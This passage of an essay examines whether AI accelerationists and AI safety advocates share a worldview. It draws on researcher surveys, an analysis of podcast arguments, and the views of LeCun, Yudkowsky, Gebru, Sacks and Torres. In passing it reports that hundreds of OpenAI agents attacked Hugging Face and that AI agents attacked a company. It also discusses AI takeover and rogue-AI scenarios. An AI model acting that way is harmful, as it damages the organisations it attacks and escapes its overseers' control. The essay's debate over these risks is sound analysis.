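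This result fits poorly with Field's explanation. If people doubted the danger mainly because nobody had explained it to them, an explanation by a leading computer scientist should have changed their views at least a little. Field takes their resistance as a sign that the two outlooks are robust, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one of them rests on ignorance. However, the texts took less than five minutes to read. Also, only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

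A sceptic could also argue that concern comes from knowing less about the technology, because the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. Unfamiliarity with the safety arguments can't explain LeCun's view, since he was arguing with Russell about the coffee robot in 2019.

Where researchers work may shape their views as much as what they read. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Interviewees at the leading AI companies said they regularly discussed AI that improves itself, and that their managers encouraged this. A PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject in academia risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some lab researchers said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the labs,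 which supports the self-selection account. One former lab researcher gave a simpler explanation, that people in the labs had repeatedly seen the sceptics' predictions fail.

The interviews also covered the idea of an intelligence explosion, which Field's earlier survey did not. Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, though technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. These figures can't be generalized to the whole profession, because Field and colleagues sought out people who had worked on self-improving AI or thought hard about it.

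### What newer surveys add

A more basic weakness of Field's percentages is that nine out of ten people invited did not reply. People with no interest in AI safety may have ignored the invitation, in which case the tool view is more common than 37%. Sceptics with strong opinions may equally have been keen to answer, in which case it is less common.

Respondents also gave these answers before hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before language models made computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem. Those events bear directly on whether AIs will have drives of their own and whether existing methods can match the best scientists. Expert opinion can change quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that between surveys in 2022 and 2023, the median date by which AI researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance moved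 from 2060 to 2047. It also reports that rewording such questions can change the answers substantially.

Of the surveys published in 2026, the one by O'Donovan and colleagues comes closest to repeating Field's questions, although its data is from 2024. It asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, and 3,718 people answered. Only 3.4% named existential risk, and another 4.0% named alignment and control. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, adds that nearly 25% mentioned malicious use, misuse or careless overuse. One respondent wrote, "Nothing, it's just a software."

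O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. The answers suggest that researchers think first of what people will do with AI. But they do not show that 97% of respondents dismiss an AI takeover, because someone whose greatest worry is mass unemployment may worry almost as much about a takeover.

People can also expect catastrophe from AI without seeing it as an agent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if companies and governments carried on as usual. With practical safeguards, five risks still exceeded 10%. These included cyberattacks and weapons, unemployment and inequality, and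 the centralisation of power, all of which people could cause using AI that only follows instructions.

### Reasons for optimism on a podcast

Ratings on a five-point scale show what people believe but not why. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) looked for the reasons in the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose guests have included LeCun, Andreessen, Huang and Yudkowsky. The paper came out in December 2025, and a September 2026 revision covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

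Their method breaks each guest's argument into a chain of steps that leads to a conclusion. LeCun's, for example, runs roughly from the forecast that superintelligence will emerge gradually, through the causal claim that developers can add guardrails at each stage, to the conclusion that the risks are manageable. Two language models, Claude and DeepSeek, separately extracted the chains, including steps the guest left unstated. A third, GPT-4.1, compared the results and produced the final version. Two doctoral students checked 200 chains, and both accepted 196 without reservation.

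The analysis produced 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, of which 87 were optimistic about existential risk and 106 pessimistic. The four commonest kinds of optimistic reasoning were these:

| Reason for optimism | Chains | Speakers | Premise concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credible path leads to superintelligence in the near term | 10 | 10 | Rejects arrival |
| The danger is human misuse, because AI has no will of its own | 8 | 8 | Rejects independence |
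| AI lacks the drives that evolution gave people | 6 | 5 | Rejects independence |
| Superintelligent AI will solve other threats to humanity | 6 | 5 | Expects superintelligence |

The two reasons based on rejecting AI's independence together appear in 14 chains, so the tool view is at least as prominent among these optimists as doubts about timing. Very few guests relied on the bottlenecks that economists stress when they argue against an intelligence explosion. Some optimists contradict others, since one group is reassured by the belief that superintelligence is not coming soon and another by the belief that it will rescue humanity. Four chains include the prediction that AI will carry life from Earth into space.

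Truong and colleagues also paired optimists with pessimists and traced each disagreement to its roots. For existential risk, about 40% of the roots were claims about what causes what, 26% were forecasts, and only 11% were judgements about what is good or bad. The 2025 version, which had fewer conclusions and limited the last category to moral premises, put that share at about 1%. Values look secondary in both versions, but their share depends heavily on the method.

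Fridman chooses his guests, so they are not a representative sample, and someone who thinks extinction is unlikely does not necessarily want AI built faster. The method is more informative about individual disputes. Applied to LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, it identifies seven points of disagreement. Four follow from their different forecasts of whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The two men also disagree about whether good AIs could contain rogue ones, and whether the record of learning from past accidents is relevant to one that nobody survives.

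## Whether the disagreement defeats the claim of a shared worldview

LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree mainly about what will happen rather than what would be good. Torres placed accelerationists an inch from effective altruists on the map of ideologies while knowing that many effective altruists fear extinction and most accelerationists dismiss that fear. More examples of such disagreement therefore do not by themselves refute the claim of a shared worldview. Whether the claim holds depends on which beliefs the two camps are supposed to share and who belongs to them. Writers who call the camps alike mean at least four different things.

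| Version | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | All accelerationists and all AI safety advocates hold the five premises | A single clear exception |
| Narrow | Effective accelerationists and longtermists hold them | Leaders of either movement who reject them |
| Ancestry | Both camps took their ideas from the same earlier thinkers | Members whose ideas came from elsewhere |
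| Interest | Both camps help the same companies by making AI sound more powerful than it is | Members who make it sound weaker, or whose demands would cost the companies money |

### A claim about everybody

LeCun's views are enough to refute the claim that all AI accelerationists share a worldview. He opposes slowing AI development, but he denies that superintelligence is near, that it will arrive through an intelligence explosion, and that machines will have aims of their own.

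The safety camp has exceptions too. Brennan, writing in *Asterisk*, a magazine with close ties to effective altruism, points out that an effective altruist can accept the arguments for worrying about advanced AI and still reject transhumanism. In the 2023 discussion that Truthdig published, Gebru likewise said that Yoshua Bengio "was not in that bundle" and had turned into a "full-blown Doomer" after talking to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute.

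In their joint paper, Gebru and Torres accept that some people working towards AGI do not hold these views, so they do not defend the universal version of the claim. The list of rich adherents that Jaiswal takes from the paper includes Andreessen but not LeCun or Sacks, who are also not mentioned in the 2023 discussion. Brennan complains that Torres is less careful elsewhere and treats everyone who accepts one of the ideas as accepting all of them. This complaint has some merit. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) calls TESCREAL the "dominant, orthodox worldview within Silicon Valley", which a reader could easily take to cover anyone in the industry with strong opinions about AI.

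Brennan better describes what the camps have in common. A medieval peasant who listened to Republicans and Democrats would notice that both believe in elections, free speech and equal laws, which the parties seldom mention because neither disputes them. Similarly, Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely and Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are responsible for deaths, but according to Brennan both camps assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI is among the technologies that matter most, and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread across the stars.

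Brennan's list assumes less than the five premises, since it includes neither a takeover nor a single winner, and it fits more people. LeCun clearly accepts that human minds are not unique and that AI matters a great deal. He rejects the sudden strangeness because he expects gradual progress, and he has not made space settlement part of his case for AI, so he accepts about half the list. But most politicians and most critics of AI also think it matters a great deal, and the looser the assumptions become, the less they distinguish Silicon Valley from everybody else. People who share assumptions can also have large disagreements, as Republicans and Democrats have had over wars and civil rights while agreeing that there should be elections.

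### Effective accelerationists and longtermists

The narrow version of the claim is much easier to defend. Verdon and the longtermists both look forward to a civilisation spread across the universe, and both would accept digital minds as its inhabitants. Yudkowsky accepts all four of the other premises, but Verdon accepts each only with a large qualification. The writer Molly White overlooks these qualifications in a passage that *Effective obfuscation* quotes. She says both ideologies take it as given that a super-powerful AGI is "just around the corner", but Verdon gives no date.

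Torres finds another link in the safety camp's vocabulary. Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and in Torres's reading it covers any event that would prevent a cosmic posthuman utopia. By that definition, nobody can work to reduce existential risk without wanting the utopia. But many people who now speak of existential risk from AI simply mean that everybody might die, and a person can object to that without wanting a posthuman utopia.

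Better evidence comes from people in effective altruism who would let AI inherit the future, as Verdon would. Williams (2026) says in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists have become too entangled with the AI industry and too willing to put machines in charge of the future, and wants humanists to take the lead instead. Joe Carlsmith, then a senior adviser at the EA funder Open Philanthropy, gave an interview in a personal capacity for The Trajectory's podcast series about "worthy successors" to humanity. The episode's title, *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, is milder than the series title, since an AI-powered civilisation could still include people.

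This openness undermines the idea that safety advocates all want to keep people in charge for ever. LeCun, who expects people to be the machines' boss, doesn't share this openness, and safety advocates disagree about it among themselves. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warns in his essay *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a cosmos full of blissful AIs.

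Torres thinks a deeper agreement underlies such arguments. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) distinguishes successionists, who would let independent machines displace humanity, from people who want to become posthuman themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Sam Altman, who belongs to the second group, has argued that people will survive superintelligence only by merging, and he signed up with a company called Nectome to have his brain digitised if he dies too early. Torres expects either plan to end in human extinction, because posthumans would have no reason to keep ordinary people who used up resources and contributed nothing.

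The prediction may be right, but Torres is the one making it, not the people Torres describes. Torres concedes that Dario Amodei, another of the examples, would "probably never publicly say" that our species should die out, and that some people want humans and posthumans to coexist. A driver who speeds does not want to crash, even if speeding makes a crash likely. To show that both camps favour extinction, Torres would need examples of people who accept the consequence as well as the plan. Some successionists accept it, but they are a much smaller group than the people who hope to live longer or think faster.

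The narrow version also leaves out Sacks, LeCun, Huang and most of the Trump administration, who have had far more influence over chips, research and regulation than Verdon's online movement. A defender could exclude them by using "accelerationist" only for people who hold the premises. The claim would then be true by definition, but it would not apply to most of the people fighting safety rules in Washington.

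Torres came close to this in a post of October 2026, which calls TESCREAL a name for Silicon Valley's dominant worldview and a TESCREAList "just someone who accepts this worldview". The definition of a TESCREAList needs no evidence, just as Keynesians are by definition economists who accept Keynes's theory. But it would take evidence to show that most officials in a finance ministry are Keynesians, and it would likewise take evidence to show that the worldview Torres describes is dominant in Silicon Valley. A survey could provide it by asking founders, investors and engineers about each premise separately. Field's survey had fewer than 20 industry respondents. They leaned further towards the tool view than the academics did, but the results do not show whether any of them were founders or investors.

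People can adopt the label without accepting the premises. Truthdig reported in June 2023 that Andreessen had called himself a TESCREAList. He published his essay describing AI as a tool that same month.

### Common ancestors

Gebru and Torres trace all seven ideologies to transhumanism, and transhumanism to the eugenics that Francis Galton founded in the nineteenth century. If both camps inherited their ideas from this source, they could belong to one family even where they now disagree.

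LeCun's ideas have a different origin. The neural networks he works on descend from research on the brain's visual system and from the learning machines of the 1950s. He finished his doctorate in Paris in 1987. According to Globaia, the first organised transhumanists founded the Extropy Institute a year later. In 1989, at Bell Labs, he and his colleagues trained a network to read handwritten postcodes, work that was not inspired by hopes of a posthuman future.

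Gebru ties Geoffrey Hinton to the bundle through his student Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI. This test of membership is too easy to pass. LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory after his doctorate, which links him to OpenAI through Hinton and Sutskever, yet he thinks its methods cannot produce human-level AI. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that LeCun's fellow Turing Award winners, Hinton and Bengio, have since joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. LeCun shares their scientific background but thinks no such explosion will happen.

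The case for Sacks looks stronger because of his ties to Thiel, but those ties don't show that he holds the ideas Thiel funded. Sacks was chief operating officer of PayPal when Thiel ran it, and the two had already written a book together, *The Diversity Myth* (1995), about multiculturalism at Stanford. Thiel later paid for much of the early work of Yudkowsky's institute. Sacks does share the extropians' belief that markets, not governments, should steer technology. But American conservatives believed this long before anybody wrote about extropy, and the extropians' own phrase for it, "spontaneous order", is one that the economist Friedrich Hayek made famous.

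James Hughes and Eli Sennesh object to the TESCREAL argument's whole method. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, a 2023 essay for Hughes's think tank, they call the argument a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles. Hughes is a sociologist who once led the World Transhumanist Association and has argued for democratic control of new technology and equal access to it.

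The bundle contains incompatible views. Ben Goertzel, its leading cosmist, wants to build AGI, while Yudkowsky, its leading rationalist, wants to stop anyone from building it. Max More's extropians trusted free markets to guide human enhancement, whereas Hughes wants the state to make sure everyone can have it. In the 1920s, the left-wing British scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal were already writing about babies grown outside the womb, redesigned bodies and settlements in space. If socialists and libertarians can both draw on such ideas, a person's intellectual ancestry is a poor guide to what that person wants from AI.

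"Conspiracy theory" is too strong a charge, though. Gebru and Torres describe donations, jobs and conferences that anybody can look up, and their argument doesn't depend on a secret plan. Hughes and Sennesh are more convincing when they say that people who know or fund one another may still want opposite things.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, applies the method behind the term TESCREAL to the people who coined it. It gives critics of technology their own acronym, R9PRESENTATIONALISM, for 23 tendencies, and traces them to Catholic and royalist Anglican attacks on Calvinism. One reader asked whether this was satire, but the post's author continued to defend the history. Another found it hard to believe that secular writers who think the Singularity is silly are covertly taking sides in an old theological dispute. The same reader said that overlapping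 membership doesn't make TESCREAL coherent either, and that the average effective altruist probably doesn't know what cosmism is.

A real historical link to eugenics can still prove very little about what people believe today. Galton introduced the statistical idea of correlation as well as eugenics, and Field's use of correlation to group researchers' beliefs about AI does not make that survey eugenicist. Gebru and Torres would answer that the old attitudes came along with the old ideas, and they cite the movement's preoccupation with IQ. That is a serious charge against the people it fits, but applying it to LeCun or Sacks would require evidence about them.

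### Common beneficiaries

White's main complaint is that the prospect of AI turning everyone into paperclips tomorrow, or else curing every disease, distracts people from hidden labour, biased algorithms and the rights of artists. Wallens (2026), in *Red Lines*, goes further, arguing that tech leaders' warnings of a rogue AI conceal reactionary aims.

Gebru gave examples in 2023. She said OpenAI told Congress that AI needed regulation, then talked of pulling out of the European Union when the EU regulated it. She also said the company publicised what its systems could do but quietly withdrew a tool for detecting AI-written text, after people had used such tools to falsely accuse students of cheating. Jaiswal, drawing on the *First Monday* paper, adds that talk of existential risk lets companies call themselves safety organisations while they sell unsafe products.

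Musk is the best example of someone who has encouraged both hope and fear. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments and founded his own AI company, xAI, three months later by Globaia's account. (Gebru remembered him announcing it the next day.)

The two camps need not believe the same things for any of this to be true. If one newspaper calls a drug a miracle and another calls it a menace, both make the drug seem powerful, though their editors may agree about nothing else. So the interest version is a claim about effects, or perhaps motives, rather than a shared worldview.

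This version doesn't fit LeCun and Sacks either, at least in its usual form. LeCun says publicly that the leading companies are taking the wrong approach to intelligence, which may help his own start-up but not OpenAI. Sacks helps AI companies by making AI sound less dangerous. A defender could widen the version to include anyone whose words help the industry in some way, but it would then include Gebru, because dismissing superintelligence as hype also makes AI seem less in need of special controls.

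Yudkowsky is an even harder case, because the indefinite pause he wants would halt AI companies' main line of research. His warnings might still help sell AI as long as no government acts on them. The best way to tell marketing from conviction is to see what people do when a rule would cost them money. By Gebru's account, OpenAI failed this test in Europe, but that isn't evidence about the motives of safety advocates who own no AI company and have nothing to sell.

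Torres also has a reason to resist the idea that the beliefs are only a cover. Torres writes that the founders of the AI companies set them up "not for profit, but to realize this 'techno-utopian' vision". Torres shared that vision as a member of the movement from 2009 to 2019, so at least one believer was sincere. A critic could combine this with Wallens's argument by saying that people in the race sincerely hope for utopia but only pretend to fear apocalypse. But a critic who says these beliefs drive the race cannot also say that nobody in it holds them.

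### The ideas behind the race

The best defence of Gebru and Torres is that they never meant to describe every supporter of fast AI. Globaia's guide to their paper says the claim is about the people who set the race's goals "and write its cheques". On this reading, LeCun's disagreement does not refute the claim. Similarly, many Apollo engineers may have cared little about beating the Soviet Union, but the United States still went to the Moon because of that rivalry.

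The early history of the AI companies supports this reply. DeepMind's founders got funding from Thiel after meeting him around the 2010 Singularity Summit, and Musk, Thiel, Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and describes Amodei as one of the very first effective altruists. The old enthusiasm also persists. *The Media Is Failing Us* reproduces a February 2026 post by roon, a well-known OpenAI employee, who wrote that "we all mostly believe machine intelligence is awesome" and might bring a golden age despite the risks.

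But most of the money for AI now comes from other people. Globaia's figures for Yudkowsky's institute, OpenAI and Anthropic total about $1.7 billion, including pledges. The four largest AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026 alone, about 400 times as much, and the shareholders and lenders behind that spending want a return. Torres accepts that profit has become a "significant variable" since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Early money can matter more than its size suggests, since Microsoft could not have invested billions in OpenAI if nobody had founded it. Still, the beliefs of the early founders and funders may not explain why companies and investors are pursuing AI now.

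The people who set the goals have also changed. LeCun helped set Meta's research goals for more than a decade, and Sacks helped shape the American government's AI policy. A claim of a shared worldview among people with that kind of influence has to include both men, and it describes neither of them well. The claim may well be true if it is limited to the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would then describe how the race began and would not show that Sacks and Yudkowsky share a worldview in 2026.

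Defenders can also point out that LeCun expects machines to surpass people in every domain eventually. This supports their case because it shows that he doubts the timing and the method but not the possibility. He agrees with Yudkowsky that engineers can build and improve a mind.

However, that belief is much older than the organised movements of the seven ideologies. Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. If believing in eventual superhuman machines were enough to share the worldview, a large share of computer scientists would hold it. LeCun's timing also matters in practice, because someone who expects superintelligence within three years may think no other policy matters, while someone who expects it after his own death can treat AI as an ordinary industry for now. Zoom Tech reports that in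 late November, after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, LeCun still thought true general intelligence was out of reach.

Brennan thinks that facts like these matter more to the dispute than philosophy. People who believe AI might drive humanity extinct in 30 years will worry about AI, and people who don't will worry more about climate change, whatever they think about future generations. This is right when the risk is high. With eight billion people alive, a 20% chance that everyone dies means 1.6 billion expected deaths, which people can care about without accepting longtermism. At a risk of one in a billion, the figure is eight deaths, and only the value of enormous future populations could make AI the world's most urgent problem. Philosophy therefore matters most for people who think catastrophe is very unlikely, but Brennan observes that people who worry about AI generally expect catastrophe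 soon and do not base their lives on tiny probabilities.

In much of the rest of the essay, Brennan attacks Torres for wanting to slow or stop technological innovation, which Brennan argues would cause many deaths. This is less useful here, because Torres could be wrong about innovation and still be right that e/acc and longtermism resemble each other.

### Accelerationists and AI ethics critics

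Torres's map puts AI ethics three feet from both accelerationism and effective altruism. That placement is fair if distance measures how differently people picture the cosmic future. But LeCun and Sacks agree much more with the ethics critics than with Verdon about what AI is.

Gebru told her audience in 2023, "don't buy into this super intelligence hype", which LeCun or Sacks could also have said. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the harms of automated decisions, calls superintelligence hypothetical in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) and warns against treating it as inevitable. It complains that attention goes to "imagined catastrophes with large hypothetical numbers", much as Kratsios complained about "speculative risks". *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) says that researchers cannot agree on what AGI is and dispute the scientific standing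 of claims about it. Michael I. Jordan told Cerf that superintelligence is a "science-fiction term" and that talking about it does great harm when it dominates discussion.

These people's agreement does not extend to regulation. Kratsios thinks a focus on speculative risks leads to too many rules, while AlgorithmWatch thinks it draws attention away from current harms. Gebru wants companies to prove that they have not trained their systems on stolen data, to use people's work only if those people opt in, and to stop exploiting the workers who label data and filter disturbing text. She thinks ordinary agencies can enforce much of this with their existing powers. LeCun would regulate products but not research, and Sacks calls a law to control the riskiest training "regulatory capture".

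LeCun and Gebru have also quarrelled in public, but over bias rather than superintelligence. In June 2020 a program for sharpening blurred photographs turned a picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. LeCun attributed the result to the training data, and Gebru replied that biased data did not account for all the harms of machine learning.

Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, mocks both deregulators and safety advocates by comparing AI with drones. Aviation experts spent years studying how drones might hit passenger jets or fall on people's heads. Greenwood asks readers to imagine that America had skipped this dull work in the name of innovation and instead paid "oddball drone bloggers" to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into people. Sacks might enjoy the mockery of superintelligence fears, but the case for dull safety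 rules is aimed at people like him. The comparison with drone-flying dogs also quickly became less apt, because hundreds of AI agents have attacked a company.

A simple table shows why these people's views don't all fit on a single spectrum. It leaves out their caveats, such as Sacks's remark that the AI race could still change.

| | Treats superintelligence as a real prospect | Wants binding new rules for AI companies |
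|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes |
| Verdon | Yes | No |
| Gebru | No | Yes |
| Sacks | No | No |

If the distance between two people is the number of questions on which they differ, the positions of Yudkowsky, Verdon, Gebru and Sacks fit the corners of a square but not a single line. Yudkowsky and Sacks are two steps apart, and Verdon and Gebru are each one step from both of them. On a line, Verdon and Gebru would both have to stand midway between Yudkowsky and Sacks. But Verdon and Gebru differ on both questions, so they should be two steps apart.

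This is why people can disagree about who the natural allies are. Torres groups Yudkowsky with Verdon based on the first column, while a senator counting votes for a safety bill would use the second column and group him with Gebru.

Even Gebru and Torres differ somewhat on superintelligence. Gebru calls it hype, while Torres warns that if companies build a superintelligence with their own worldview, humanity will probably die out. Brennan reports that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one. Torres is closer on that policy to Yudkowsky, a leading figure in the movement Torres opposes, than to almost any accelerationist.

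### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead separate people who expect superintelligence from people who expect AI to resemble earlier inventions. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that utopians and doomers both think of AI as something like a separate species. Narayanan and Kapoor see it as a tool and compare it to electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" even though both transformed society.

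Narayanan and Kapoor's argument starts from the delay between an invention and its effects. It takes time for researchers to develop a method, for companies to build products with it, for people to learn to use the products, and for organisations to change how they work. Factories needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric power, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades as well, most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it, so they expect much of the control over AI to come from audits, monitoring and limited permissions.

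Language models began to prove famous theorems after the essay appeared, and those results have made its doubts about superintelligence harder to hold. The results are less clearly evidence against slow adoption, since a hospital can take years to change its procedures even if a proof can be produced in a week.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly support Torres, because they too put utopian accelerationists and doomers on the same side. But their division puts Sacks on the other side, with Gebru, and being on that side does not predict a person's views on regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society more resilient, with better defences and better reporting of AI failures, and they oppose confining powerful AI to a few companies. Sacks would welcome that opposition, while Gebru would find more to like in their attention to ordinary harms.

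LeCun is hard to place even here. He shares their confidence in gradual progress and human control, but he expects machines to surpass people at everything and has founded a company to work towards such machines. Field's groups of beliefs, which contrast tools with agents, suit him better, because he differs most sharply from Yudkowsky over whether a machine smarter than people would have any goals its designers had not given it.
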